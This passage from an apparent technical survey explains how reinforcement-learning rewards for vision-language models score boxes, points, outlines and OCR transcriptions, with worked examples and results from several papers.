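GIoU ranges from just above −1 to 1. If two predictions of the right size both miss the mug at [150, 100, 350, 300], each has an IoU of 0, but GIoU gives the nearer one a higher score. The first prediction, [360, 100, 560, 300], starts 10 pixels to the right of the mug. The enclosing box is 410 by 200 pixels, or 82,000 in area, and the two boxes together cover 80,000, so the GIoU is −2,000/82,000, or about −0.02. The second, [750, 100, 950, 300], is 400 pixels from the mug. Its enclosing box has an area of 160,000, so the GIoU is −80,000/160,000 = −0.5.

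A nearer box deserves a better score if the model found the right mug but wrote poor coordinates. But if it drew a neat box around the notebook beside the mug, it misunderstood the phrase just as badly as if it had chosen a lamp across the room. GRPO makes this problem worse because, when every box in a group misses, it still reinforces the nearest one at full strength. GIoU was also designed for detectors that learn by following its gradient. Reinforcement learning does not need that gradient, so GIoU only helps here by breaking ties between misses.

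Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Feedback*, deal with failed groups by having the model revise an answer. The model first writes a single answer. A follow-up prompt then asks for a revision, and the model writes a group of eight revised answers, which GRPO compares with each other. In one example, the best of eight ordinary answers had an IoU of 0.15 and would have earned no reward. The best of eight revisions had an IoU of 0.75, so the model could learn from the case.

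They also reward each revision for improving on the first answer. For this they use a cost that still varies when boxes do not touch:

cost = ⅓ × [(1 − IoU) + box distance + point distance]

The distances are between the predicted and reference coordinates, scaled to the image size. The cost includes a point distance because the model also writes a point inside the object. The improvement is the fraction of the first answer's cost that the revision removes, or 0 if the revision is worse. Suppose the first answer's box doesn't overlap the reference box at all, and it has a box distance of 0.3 and a point distance of 0.2, so its cost is 0.5. A revision that still has no overlap but halves both distances has a cost of 0.42 and an improvement of 0.17. A revision with an IoU of 0.7 and distances of 0.03 and 0.02 has a cost of 0.12 and an improvement of 0.77. The reward adds five times the improvement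 to the usual terms for accuracy and format. The method then multiplies each advantage by 1 plus the improvement, which strengthens the updates from the most improved revisions.

On RefCOCOg, the share of boxes with an IoU above 0.5 rose from 85.92 per cent with ordinary GRPO to 86.79 with revision, and to 87.64 with both revision and the improvement bonus. The gains were larger on ReasonSeg, where finding the object takes some reasoning. There, the overlap between predicted and true outlines rose from 62.54 to 64.97 with revision and 66.99 with both. Removing the box terms from the cost lowered the RefCOCOg score to 86.04, while removing the point term made almost no difference.

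It is less clear why the bonus helps. All revisions in a group share the same first answer, so the bonus ranks them by their own distance from the correct answer. A reward based on distance could rank ordinary rollouts in the same way. The ablation adds the bonus only on top of revision, so it can't show whether the gain depends on revision or comes only from ranking by distance. The model trains on revised answers but gives only one answer in use, so what it learns from revising has to carry over to first attempts. The test scores suggest that it does to some extent.

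### Small objects and small differences

IoU measures error relative to the size of the object. If a box is the right size but sits 5 pixels too far to one side, its IoU is 35/45, or 0.78, on a 40-pixel square and 395/405, or 0.98, on a 400-pixel square. A fixed threshold is much harder to meet on small objects. At a threshold of 0.7, a box can be about 7 pixels off on the small square and about 70 on the large one. At V-Triune's final threshold of 0.99, a box one pixel too narrow fails on the small square, because its IoU is 39/40, or 0.975.

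This is reasonable if relative error is what matters. Being 5 pixels off is worse on a coat button than on a coat. But annotators are off by roughly the same number of pixels on both, which makes the reward noisier on small objects. If the annotator placed the whole box 3 pixels too far left, a perfect prediction would score 37/43, or 0.86, on the 40-pixel square and 0.985 on the 400-pixel one.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation amplifies this noise. IoUs of 0.91, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.89 give advantages of about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. For an object 200 pixels wide, a difference of 0.01 near an IoU of 0.9 is a shift of about one pixel. Differences smaller than the likely error in the reference box can therefore affect training as much as larger ones.

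Kimi K2.5's training objective subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. The advantages for the nearly tied group would be +0.01, 0, 0 and −0.01, compared with +0.22, +0.14, −0.05 and −0.30 for the group with IoUs from 0.30 to 0.82, so trivial differences in IoU have little effect on training. The disadvantage is that the scale of each reward matters. If one task's rewards range from 0 to 1 and another's from 0.8 to 0.9, the first will dominate training on both, even when the model has just as much left to learn from the second.

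According to the *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report*, Keye-VL-2.0 keeps the division and discards groups whose rewards are all equal. This removes a group of four rollouts that all score 0.90 but keeps the group that ranges from 0.89 to 0.91. The quantised reward handles the second group better, because all four boxes earn 1 and so have zero advantage. Rounding IoU discards differences too small to trust, which is probably the best argument for it. But with rounding, a box earns nothing more for an IoU above 0.7, which may be too low for users who need tight boxes.

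### Several objects at once

A request for all the mugs in a photograph raises a new problem, because the program has to decide which predicted box belongs to which mug. Taking the closest pair first can go wrong. Suppose mug A spans 100 to 300 pixels across and mug B, partly behind it, spans 200 to 400. The model draws one box from 140 to 340 and another from 0 to 200, all of the same height. The IoUs are:

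| | Mug A | Mug B |
|---|---|---|
| First box | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Second box | 0.33 | 0 |

Taking the closest pair first gives the first box to mug A and leaves the second with mug B, for a total of 0.67. Giving the first box to B and the second to A raises the total to 0.87. Hungarian matching finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total without trying every possible pairing.

The next step is to turn the matched IoUs into one number that accounts for missed and surplus boxes. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are right, recall is the share of reference boxes that the model found, and F1 is a kind of average of the two that stays low if either is low. To give partial credit, the program counts each match as its IoU instead of as 1. If S is the sum of the matched IoUs, n the number of predicted boxes and m the number of reference boxes, then precision is S/n, recall is S/m,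 and

F1 = 2S / (n + m)

Kimi K2.5's box reward is of this kind. Under this formula, an extra box raises the reward if its expected contribution to S is more than half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.56, for example, the box must be expected to contribute more than 0.28. The reward therefore encourages fairly bold guessing when the rest of the answer is weak.

Keye-VL-2.0 uses two box rewards. For finding edits between two pictures, it combines a soft F-score with the sum of the matched IoUs divided by the number of edits or the number of predicted boxes, whichever is larger, and subtracts a penalty for duplicate boxes. If there are three edits and the model has found two, adding a useless third box doesn't lower the IoU term, because the larger number is still 3. The F-score and the duplicate penalty discourage such boxes. When the pictures are identical, the reward favours an empty answer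 and penalises any box.

For general grounding, Keye-VL-2.0 bases the reward on both the minimum and the mean IoU of the matched boxes. The minimum has to reach a threshold before an answer can earn a high reward, and the mean gives finer credit. An answer with IoUs of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 has a higher mean than one with three IoUs of 0.65, but only the second finds all three objects reasonably well. The threshold suits users who need every object, but one faulty reference box can hold down the reward for an otherwise excellent answer.

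Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Traceable Evidence Enhanced Visual Grounded Reasoning*, use a simpler score without one-to-one matching. Recall is the average, over all reference boxes, of each box's highest IoU with any predicted box. Precision is the average, over all predicted boxes, of each box's highest IoU with any reference box. The box reward is the mean of recall and precision. The model writes the predicted boxes while reasoning about a multiple-choice or open question, and it receives separate rewards for the answer and the format.

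They tested both halves on TreeBench, their set of 405 difficult questions about small objects in crowded photographs:

| Box reward | Correct answers (%) | Mean IoU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0 | 27.2 |
| Precision only | 45.4 | 20.6 |
| Recall only | 0.0 | 78.3 |
| Both | 50.4 | 44.0 |

When the reward used only recall, the model listed so many boxes that it never reached an answer, though its mean IoU was by far the highest. That failure is too large to be chance. With only precision, the model tended to leave objects out. The five-point difference in correct answers between precision alone and both terms is about twenty questions, so it might be smaller or larger in another run.

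In Visual-RFT, Liu and colleagues average the detection reward over only the boxes in the output, so missed objects are left out. Each box contributes its IoU with the reference box it matches, or 0 if it has no match above a threshold. The table below compares the three scores on a photograph with three mugs. The last column assumes that each mug can match only one box.

| Model's answer | F1 with partial credit | Recall-and-precision IoU | Average over output boxes |
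|---|---|---|---|
| Two mugs, IoUs 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| The same, plus a box on nothing | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| The same two, with the 0.8 box repeated | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Only the mug with IoU 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

All three penalise a box on nothing. But repeating a good box slightly raises the recall-and-precision score, because the program can match both copies to the same mug. The average over output boxes is highest when the model outputs only its best box and ignores the other two mugs. Deng and colleagues' reward has a similar weakness. It averages over valid matches only and then applies the pass mark, so the model would get full marks for boxing one mug out of three, or for one good box among many bad ones. This matters little on RefCOCO, where a phrase normally describes a single object, but the reward would work poorly for finding every mug.

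Visual-RFT also asks for a confidence between 0 and 1 with each box, because mAP uses confidence to rank detections. A matched box with confidence c earns c, and an unmatched one earns 1 − c. This sounds as if it should teach honest confidence, but it teaches extreme confidence. If a box has a probability p of matching, the expected reward is

p × c + (1 − p) × (1 − c)

This is linear in c, so the best choice is always c = 1 if p is above one half and c = 0 if it is below. With p = 0.7, honestly reporting 0.7 earns 0.58 on average, while reporting 1 earns 0.70. If the reward were 1 minus the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, reporting 0.7 would earn 0.79 on average and reporting 1 would earn 0.70. Extreme values also defeat the purpose of the term, since mAP depends on ranking boxes by confidence, and boxes that all have a confidence of 1 cannot be ranked.

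The complete reward still worked well in Liu and colleagues' tests. They trained a two-billion-parameter model on 65 COCO categories and tested it on 15 others, where mAP rose from 9.8 to 31.3. On 13 rare categories from LVIS, a dataset with many more object categories, it rose from 2.7 to 20.7. In their detection experiments, they first asked the model whether a category was present and requested boxes only if it was, which probably helped limit false detections. These results do not isolate the effect of the confidence term, which may have contributed little. The results suggest that an imperfect reward can improve a weak model considerably, perhaps because the model's early mistakes are large enough to affect any sensible overlap score.

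### Points

A robot reaching for a mug, or a program clicking a button on a screen, often needs just one point on the object, and many points would be correct. If the annotator marked the centre of the mug at (250, 200) and the model answers (200, 150), its point is about 71 pixels away but still on the mug. A reward based on distance from the annotator's point would penalise that correct answer.

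Su, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PointRL*, avoid this by scoring points against regions. They took existing boxes, outlines and other labels and wrote instructions that ask for points. The program gives full credit to any point inside the target region. Outside it, credit depends on the distance d to the nearest part of the region:

credit = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

For most tasks σ is 40 pixels. A point 20 pixels outside the region would get 0.88, one 60 pixels outside 0.32, and one 100 pixels outside 0.04. Because 0.88 is too high for a miss, the program also caps the credit for any point outside the region. The cap is 0.70 when the region is an accurate outline, 0.55 when it comes from a box, and 0.35 when the label is only approximate. When the label is a single point, the reward has to be based on the distance to that point. With σ at 40, the answer at (200, 150) would earn 0.21.

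Requests for several objects need the same care as with boxes. PointRL pairs points with targets by Hungarian matching. Half of the reward is a local score, which averages the matched credit per predicted point and per target. The other half is a product of target coverage, a count score and a duplicate score. The count score is

exp(−1.2 × surplus points / targets − 3 × missing points / targets)

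so a missing point costs more than a surplus one. The duplicate score falls with the share of pairs of points that lie within 5 pixels of each other.

If a photograph shows four mugs and the model points correctly to three of them and stops, the local score is 0.875, coverage is 0.75 and the count score is 0.47, for a reward of 0.61. If it finds all four and adds a stray point, the reward is 0.82. If it finds three and puts a fourth point far from any mug, the count is right and the reward is 0.75, so guessing blindly earns more than leaving the fourth mug out. This agrees with PointArena, the benchmark that Su and colleagues used, which gives no credit unless the count is right and every point is on target. But a user might well prefer three correct points to four with one wrong.

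By the same formula, repeating one of the three correct points earns 0.69, which is also more than the model would earn by stopping at three. To prevent this, the developers add a rule that caps the reward at 0.3 when the model points repeatedly to the same target. When an instruction starts from a given point, such as moving from it to the nearest chair, another rule caps the reward at 0.25 if the model stays near that point and misses the target.

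Training on 1,647 examples raised a four-billion-parameter model's accuracy on PointArena from 56.11 to 65.58 per cent, and a two-billion-parameter model's from 25.25 to 56.82. Su and colleagues also tried partial versions of the reward on the larger model:

| Reward | Counting (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 47.45 | 56.11 |
| Distance credit only | 59.18 | 60.18 |
| Distance credit and coverage | 57.14 | 62.42 |
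| Full reward | 60.71 | 65.58 |

Credit for distance alone produced most of the gain on counting tasks, where the model has to point to every instance. Adding coverage raised the overall score but not the counting score, even though coverage is meant for tasks with several targets. Each figure comes from one checkpoint, and Su and colleagues do not claim the differences between versions are statistically significant. They also did not test the count and duplicate terms separately.

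Some of the improvement carried over to boxes, although the reward had scored only points. On Ref-Adv, a grounding test with many similar objects, the larger model's accuracy rose from 52.28 to 54.29 per cent at an IoU threshold of 0.5, and from 37.83 to 41.16 per cent at 0.75. The model may have become better at choosing the right object, which both pointing and drawing a box require.

### Outlines

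A box describes many shapes poorly. The box around a pen lying diagonally on a desk contains mostly desk. A model can instead write a polygon, a list of corner points that trace the object's outline, and a program can score it by IoU in almost the same way as a box. The program fills in the predicted and reference outlines, then divides the number of pixels inside both by the number inside at least one. Kimi K2.5 uses this reward for polygons.

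IoU suits polygons well because it depends only on the area inside the outline. Two lists of corners can trace the same shape even if they start at different places, run in opposite directions or use different numbers of points. If one list is the reference answer, SFT would penalize the other at almost every token, while both would get the full IoU score. The program still needs a fixed rule for outlines that cross themselves, since it is otherwise unclear which parts are inside.

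The main limitation of IoU is that it weighs each part of an object only by its area. If the handle makes up 5 per cent of a mug's area, an otherwise perfect outline that leaves it out still has an IoU of 0.95. That may be fine for counting mugs, but not for guiding a robot that has to pick one up by the handle. A crude outline can also earn substantial credit. For example, a tight rectangle around a right-angled triangle has an IoU of 0.5.

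Liu and colleagues' group-revision model writes a box and a point for each object instead of a polygon, then passes them to SAM 2, a separate segmentation model, which draws the outline. The training reward needs to score only the box and the point, which are short and easy for the language model to write. But the outline also depends on SAM 2, so a correct box and point can still lead to a bad outline, which the reward doesn't measure.

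## Turning edit distance into a reward

Partial credit matters more as the text gets longer, because exact match scores a transcription 0 if even one character is wrong. Suppose a model reads each character correctly 99 per cent of the time and its errors are independent. It will transcribe an 80-character line perfectly in about 45 per cent of rollouts, so even with exact match, most GRPO groups will contain both correct and incorrect rollouts to compare. On a 2,000-character page, only about two rollouts in a billion would be perfect, so in practically every group, all the rollouts would score 0.

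Edit similarity still separates those rollouts. Four transcriptions of the page with 10, 20, 20 and 30 wrong characters score 0.995, 0.990, 0.990 and 0.985, which gives advantages of about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) uses the same reward for language models that start with almost no chance of writing the exact target.

Even with partial credit, some pages aren't useful for training. *MinerU2.5-Pro* removes samples whose rewards are already very high, because the model has little left to learn from them. It also removes samples with very low rewards, where the page is too hard or the reference is wrong.

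### The denominator

The program has to divide the edit distance by a length, since otherwise long texts would nearly always score worse than short ones. It can use the longer of the two texts or always use the reference. The choice makes no difference when the output is too short, but it matters a great deal when the output is too long. For a reference of 100 characters:

| Output | Edit distance | Score, dividing by the longer text | Score, dividing by the reference |
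|---|---|---|---|
| 50 characters missing | 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50 surplus characters | 50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Whole text written twice | 100 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Whole text written four times | 300 | 0.25 | −2 |

Dividing by the length of the longer text keeps the score between 0 and 1, because the edit distance can't exceed that length. Dividing by the reference length punishes surplus text more, which seems useful against a model that repeats itself, but one very long rollout can then shrink the differences between the other rollouts' advantages. Suppose three rollouts score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 and the fourth writes the text four times. Dividing by the longer text gives the three good rollouts advantages of +0.75, +0.57 and +0.40. Dividing by the reference gives them +0.62, +0.58 and +0.54, so the model learns little from the group except to stop repeating text. Developers can set negative scores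 to 0, but then writing the text twice scores the same as writing it a hundred times.

The denominator also affects whether a model should transcribe doubtful marks. Suppose a page has 100 clear characters and a faint line of 50 more, which may be text or ink showing through from the back of the sheet. If the program divides by the longer text, wrongly adding the line and wrongly omitting it both score 0.67, so the model does best by writing the line whenever it is more likely than not to be real. If the program divides by the reference, wrongly adding the line scores 0.50 and wrongly omitting it scores 0.67, so the model does best by writing the line only when the probability that it is real exceeds 60 per cent. Dividing by the longer text therefore seems the better default, unless invented text is worse for the user than missing text.

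### Characters or words

The same algorithm can count whole words instead of characters. In "Total due: 1,250.00", one misread digit is one error in 19 characters, for a score of 0.95, or one error in three words, for a score of 0.67. Counting words penalizes small slips more heavily, but it penalizes a word with one wrong letter as much as gibberish. It also requires a rule for splitting text into words, which is awkward for Chinese text because it has no spaces between words.

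Character and word edit distance can rank rollouts differently. Suppose the reference is "Payment due within thirty days". One rollout has "fifty" instead of "thirty", which is three character edits in one word. Another reads "Paymemt due witbin thirty days", which is two character edits in two words. The second rollout scores higher by characters (0.93 to 0.90), but the first scores higher by words (0.80 to 0.60), even though it changes the terms of payment. Characters give the better ranking here only because "fifty" needs more edits than the two misspellings.

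Some rewards combine word-level comparison with edit distance. *VAR RL Done Right* (2026), which covers models that draw words inside images, compares lowercased words, using edit distance to measure how similar they are. It then subtracts a penalty based on how much the characters in the two texts differ, ignoring order, to discourage drawing too much or too little text.

### What the program evens out before comparing

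Before comparing two texts, a program can remove differences that the developers consider unimportant, such as whether a quotation mark is straight or curly. References are often inconsistent about such details. Without this step, two rollouts that differ only in a quotation mark's style would get advantages of +1 and −1.

According to the *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report*, the OCR reward for Keye-VL-2.0 evens out case, whitespace and punctuation before matching the output with the reference. If a program does this by lowercasing the text and deleting spaces and punctuation, all three of these lines become "totaldue125000":

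- Total due: 1,250.00
- total due 1250.00
- TOTAL DUE: 125,000

The reward then doesn't penalize the model for getting the capitals, the colon or the decimal point wrong, even though losing the decimal point in the third line makes the bill a hundred times larger. A minus sign could also disappear if the program treats it as a hyphen. On a full page, deleting whitespace would also delete the breaks between paragraphs.

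This reward doesn't push the model towards punctuation mistakes. Rollouts that differ only in punctuation get the same score, so the model mostly keeps its existing habits, and the reward doesn't correct them if they drift. That may be acceptable for reading shop signs, but a narrower rule would be safer for invoices, such as merging repeated spaces and treating all quotation marks alike while leaving everything between digits unchanged.

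### Answers and form fields

Many users want only a few values from a form, or the answer to one question about it, rather than a transcription. In the first task, called key information extraction, the model returns named fields in a structured format such as JSON. In the *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report*, a program first checks that the JSON is valid and then matches its fields with those in the reference. The reward is based on the edit similarity of each field's value, and a missing field scores 0.

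Scoring by field stops long values from dominating short ones. Take an invoice with four fields:

| Field | Value | Characters |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Northgate Office Supplies Ltd | 29 |
| Date | 14 March 2026 | 13 |
| Number | INV-20417 | 9 |
| Total | 1,250.00 | 8 |

If the model leaves out the total and gets the rest right, a plain average over the four fields gives 0.75. Edit similarity on the four values joined into one string gives 0.86, because the total is 8 of the 59 characters. Scoring a missing field as zero also matters, because otherwise the model could raise its reward by leaving out hard fields, as it can by leaving out hard boxes when a reward averages only over the boxes in the output.

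However, partial credit also rewards guessing. If the date is illegible, leaving it out scores 0, while writing "21 March 2026" scores 0.85 for that field. A user who needs to know which values are uncertain would want the omission to score higher. Xiaomi-OCR-0's evaluation of this task requires an exact match after names and values are normalised, so a guess like this gets credit in training but none in evaluation. The model scores 59.09 per cent on that test, which uses the company's own documents.

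For questions about documents, Xiaomi-OCR-0 uses Average Normalized Levenshtein Similarity, or ANLS. In its standard form, the score is the answer's edit similarity to an accepted answer, or 0 if that similarity is 0.5 or less.

When a question has several accepted answers, the program keeps the highest score. The "average" in the name refers to how a benchmark averages these scores over all its questions. Training uses only the score for one question as the reward.

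The cut-off removes credit for accidental resemblance. If the right answer is "Tuesday", then "Monday" has an edit similarity of 0.43, mostly because both end in "day", and ANLS reduces this to 0. But "Thursday" still scores 0.75, though it is just as wrong. The cut-off also trains the model to answer briefly. If the accepted answer is "1,250.00", the reply "The total due is 1,250.00" scores 0 because 17 of its 25 characters are extra. The model can learn to give the bare value quite easily if some of its rollouts already do.

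Xiaomi-OCR-0 also gets no reward for an output that exceeds a length limit, breaks the required format or can't be parsed. One missing bracket in the JSON can therefore lower the reward as much as getting every field wrong. This penalty is reasonable if the software receiving the output would reject malformed JSON, but the developers' evaluation parses JSON leniently.

### Whole pages

Transcribing a full page introduces errors that a single line can't have. *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* (2026) lists omissions, repetition and truncation among the faults of long transcriptions. The paragraphs can also be in the wrong order, which plain edit distance penalizes too heavily. Suppose a page has three paragraphs of 300 characters each and the model moves the first to the end. Every character is right, but edit distance counts 300 deletions and 300 insertions. The similarity is about 0.33, a score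 that could also come from a page full of misread characters.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Infinity-Parser*, deal with this by splitting the reward into three terms. The program first divides both texts into segments and uses Hungarian matching to pair them, as other rewards do for boxes. The edit term is the average edit similarity of the matched pairs. The other two terms are

count = 1 − |predicted paragraphs − reference paragraphs| / reference paragraphs

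order = 1 − pairs of paragraphs in the wrong order / all pairs of paragraphs

On the page with the moved paragraph, the edit and count terms are both 1. Two of the three pairs are in the wrong order, so the order term is 0.33. The misplaced paragraph now lowers only the order term.

Under these formulas, the matching penalizes omitting a whole paragraph less than omitting a paragraph break. Suppose a page has ten paragraphs of equal length. If the model omits one and gets the rest right, the count term falls to 0.9 and the total is 2.90 out of 3, because the edit term covers only matched pairs. If the model instead transcribes every word but merges two paragraphs, the count term is again 0.9, but the merged paragraph matches only one of the two originals, with a similarity of 0.5. The edit term therefore falls to 0.94 and the total to 2.84. Scoring each unmatched reference paragraph as 0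 would fix this.

The formula adds the three terms with equal weight, although the paper calls the reward a weighted combination. Equal weights don't give the terms equal influence in GRPO, because only differences within a group matter. If the edit term ranges from 0.96 to 0.98 across the rollouts and the count term from 0.8 to 1.0, which rollouts the training reinforces will depend mostly on paragraph breaks.

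Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model, on 43,000 pages drawn at random from a collection of about 400,000, with eight rollouts per page. About 69,000 pages in the collection came from a generator that filled web-page templates with text and images, so their references are exact. The other 331,000 were real documents labelled by several specialist models. The team kept the regions where the models agreed, but still describes these labels as relatively low in quality. The references averaged 1,765 tokens, far longer than a box or a short answer.

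The team then compared rewards on OmniDocBench. The figures are edit distances, so lower is better. The first two columns average the distances for text, formulas, tables and reading order. The last column covers text recognition on nine types of page, such as books, slides and newspapers.

| Training | English pages | Chinese pages | Nine page types |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.220 | 0.265 | 0.183 |
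| SFT | 0.198 | 0.261 | 0.159 |
| Edit term only | 0.169 | 0.224 | 0.156 |
| Edit and count | 0.159 | 0.200 | 0.112 |
| Edit, count and order | 0.141 | 0.197 | 0.104 |
| SFT, then all three terms | 0.163 | 0.195 | 0.092 |

The edit term alone produced about 65 per cent of the full reward's improvement on English pages and 60 per cent on Chinese pages. On the nine page types, the edit term barely beat SFT and the count term made the largest difference, which is surprising because that column measures text and not paragraph breaks. Perhaps the count term discouraged the model from skipping or repeating passages. The order term helped most on English pages, but reading order makes up a quarter of that score, so the term partly trains the model on what the test measures. SFT before reinforcement learning gave mixed results.

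These differences are less certain than the table suggests. Each row appears to be a single run, and the paper gives the untrained model's score on the nine page types as 0.183 here but 0.230 elsewhere. An earlier version of the paper gives some idea of the noise. There, Wang and colleagues trained on up to 22,000 pages and reported a combined edit distance for English and Chinese:

| Training on 22,000 pages | Combined edit distance |
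|---|---|
| None | 0.346 |
| SFT | 0.375 |
| Edit term only | 0.287 |
| Edit and count | 0.280 |
| Edit, count and order | 0.260 |

The three rewards rank in the same order as in the later paper, which is encouraging. But with the full reward, the edit distance rose from 0.275 with 5,000 training pages to 0.324 with 15,000, then fell to 0.260 with 22,000. That swing is larger than the 0.027 that separates the edit term from the full reward. SFT made the combined score worse than no training, so it was a weak baseline. The edit reward's advantage over SFT is probably real, since it appears in both versions of the paper, but the separate contributions of count and order are harder to trust.

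In the earlier version, reinforcement learning on generated pages gave an edit distance of 0.262, compared with 0.285 for real pages and 0.273 for a mix of the two. Generated pages also did better with SFT, at 0.290 compared with 0.337 for real pages. Exact references may matter more than realistic pages here, although the generated set could also have differed in other ways.

Later work has moved towards scoring each kind of content separately. The *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026) says that most earlier reinforcement learning for documents, including the first Infinity-Parser, optimised a single narrow text signal. *TeleOCR* (2026) keeps edit similarity for text but uses TEDS for tables and CDM for formulas, both designed for those structures. *Reading or Reasoning?* (2026) also uses a separate reward function for each type of content, and leaves out any type that the reference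 doesn't contain.

These scores still have to be combined into one number for a full page. Xiaomi-OCR-0 weights each type by its share of the characters in the reference, so a table with 400 of a page's 2,000 characters counts for a fifth of the reward. Infinity-Parser's average gives every matched segment the same weight, so one wrong letter in a 10-character heading lowers the reward as much as 50 wrong letters in a 500-character paragraph. Neither weighting reflects how much the content matters to a reader, but character share at least doesn't depend on how the program splits the page.

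### What one number hides on a long page

Suppose a page has 1,600 characters of ordinary text and a table with ten rows of 40 characters each. One rollout leaves out a row of the table and gets everything else right. A second includes the whole table but has 40 single-letter errors scattered through the text. Both have an edit distance of 40 from the 2,000-character reference, so both score 1 − 40/2,000 = 0.98.

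A reader would notice the misspellings in the second transcription and could work out most of the words, but couldn't tell from the first that a row is missing. Edit distance gives the two rollouts the same score because it weighs an error only by its length. For the same reason, one wrong digit in the total due lowers the reward by 0.0005, while misreading a 200-character notice at the foot of the page can lower it by 200 times as much.

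The reward also doesn't show where the errors are. If the other two rollouts in the group score 0.94 and 0.90, the advantages are +0.90 for each of the two rollouts that score 0.98, −0.30 for the third and −1.51 for the fourth. Every token in the first rollout gets +0.90, including the one that skips from the fourth row of the table to the sixth. In the second rollout, training makes all 40 misspellings more likely.

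As with boxes, much of this misplaced credit cancels out. A word that all four rollouts transcribe correctly gets +0.90 twice, −0.30 once and −1.51 once, for a total of roughly zero. An error that appears mainly in poor rollouts gets a negative total. But a rollout can go wrong in many places on a long page, and eight or sixteen rollouts give little evidence of which errors caused which scores.

Experiments on text-only models suggest that assigning credit more precisely helps. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) compares two methods that compute the same advantages for several rewards. One gives every token the sum of the advantages, while the other directs each advantage to the tokens that matter for its reward. The second method had the best average result on all three tasks and all six models. When a few tokens decide a reward, spreading its advantage evenly gives those tokens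 only a small share. Edit distance has much the same problem when a long page contains a single wrong digit.

*P2TPO* (Zu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to documents. A program matches each paragraph, table and formula with the same element in the reference, then compares its score across the rollouts. In the example above, the rollout with the missing row has an edit similarity of 0.90 on the table and 1 on the text. The other rollout scores 1 on the table and 0.975 on the text. If these are the only two rollouts, the first gets an advantage of +1 for its text and −1 for its table, and the second gets the reverse. A single score for the page would have given both an advantage of zero.

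A missing element has no tokens to penalise, so the method scores it as 0 and applies the penalty to the tokens at the boundary where the element should have been. If every rollout gets the same imperfect score on an element, the method still applies a penalty proportional to the distance from a perfect score. Within elements that are mostly right, it moves negative credit towards the wrong characters and positive credit towards the correct ones. It then mixes this local credit with the usual advantage for the whole page.

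Zu and colleagues tested the method on a two-billion-parameter model that had already learned from 700,000 pages by SFT. They repeated each reinforcement learning run with five random seeds, which is unusually careful for this field. These are three of their 13 comparisons, with higher scores better:

| Test | After SFT | GRPO | P2TPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniDocBench v1.6 | 92.17 | 92.25 ± 0.34 | 93.12 ± 0.23 |
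| FinixDocBench | 65.30 | 69.36 ± 0.49 | 70.92 ± 0.92 |
| Wild-OmniDocBench | 80.04 | 84.67 ± 0.18 | 85.02 ± 0.21 |

P2TPO had a higher average than GRPO and three other methods with page-level credit in all 13 comparisons, leading the best of them by 0.19 to 1.56 points. On OmniDocBench, GRPO with one advantage per page hardly improved on SFT, so local credit accounts for nearly all of the gain. On the other two tests, GRPO achieved most of the gain.

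## Scoring structure and meaning instead of characters

P2TPO directs credit to the right paragraph, formula or table, but a program still has to score each one. Comparing characters is a poor way to judge whether a formula has the right meaning or a table has its values in the right places. Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo (2025) make this argument against edit distance in *Unit Test Rewards for Document OCR* and replace it with pass-or-fail tests. Their paper describes olmOCR 2, an open seven-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI that transcribes PDF pages.

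### What edit distance gets wrong

With `\frac{a}{b}` again as the reference, suppose one rollout writes the equivalent `{a \over b}` and another writes `\frac{a}{6}`, a different fraction. All three strings are 11 characters long. The correct answer is nine edits from the reference, so its edit similarity is 1 − 9/11 = 0.18, while the wrong answer is only one edit away and scores 0.91. If a GRPO group contained just these two rollouts, training would make the wrong fraction more likely.

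Poznanski and colleagues give a similar example, in which the output that typesets correctly is further from the reference LaTeX than the output that doesn't. On a full page, the wrong fraction would barely lower the score, just like the wrong digit in the total due.

Edit distance also misjudges reading order, because it can penalize a harmless change more than a dangerous one. A figure caption has no fixed place in a transcription, and most readers would accept it before or after the surrounding text. If the reference for a 1,000-character page of a repair manual puts a 200-character caption first, a rollout that puts it last needs about 200 deletions and 200 insertions, and scores about 0.60. A rollout that puts the caption in the middle of the instructions also scores about 0.60. But a rollout that swaps two 50-character steps, so that the reader opens the case before switching off the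 power, needs at most 100 edits and scores at least 0.90.

### Tests taken from the source of a page

olmOCR-bench, the institute's own benchmark, avoids these problems by checking a list of facts about each page. A test can check that:

- a phrase appears exactly as printed
- a running header, footer or page number does not appear
- one sentence comes before another
- a table cell has the right neighbour
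- a formula looks the same as the reference once rendered
- the output has no long repetitions or characters from the wrong language

For formulas, the program renders both versions with KaTeX, a library that typesets LaTeX in web pages, and compares the relative positions of the symbols, so `{a \over b}` matches `\frac{a}{b}` but `\frac{a}{6}` does not. For the caption, a test can require the second passage of main text to come directly after the first, which allows the caption before or after both.

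Checking the benchmark's tests by hand took hours, so the team needed a faster way to produce tests for training. They sampled pages from real PDFs that are hard to transcribe, such as mathematics papers. Claude Sonnet 4, a general vision-language model, analysed the layout of each page and wrote an HTML page that resembled it. Claude then compared the rendered HTML with the original and corrected the HTML. The training image is a rendering of this HTML. If Claude misread a word in the original, the mistake appears in both the image and the HTML, so the tests are still right.

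A program then creates tests from the HTML. It turns text inside header and footer tags into tests that the text is absent, each formula into a rendering test, and randomly chosen table cells into tests of position. The team made 30,381 tests for 2,186 pages, about 14 per page. At roughly 12 cents a page, the set cost about $260.

The main reward is the share of a page's tests that the rollout passes, so passing four out of six earns 0.67. Two further rewards encourage the model to end its output properly and to begin with a few facts about the page, such as its language. The team started from a Qwen2.5-VL-7B model that had undergone supervised fine-tuning on 267,962 pages. They trained it with GRPO for one pass through the synthetic pages, with 28 rollouts per page. They did this with six random seeds and averaged the resulting models' weights.

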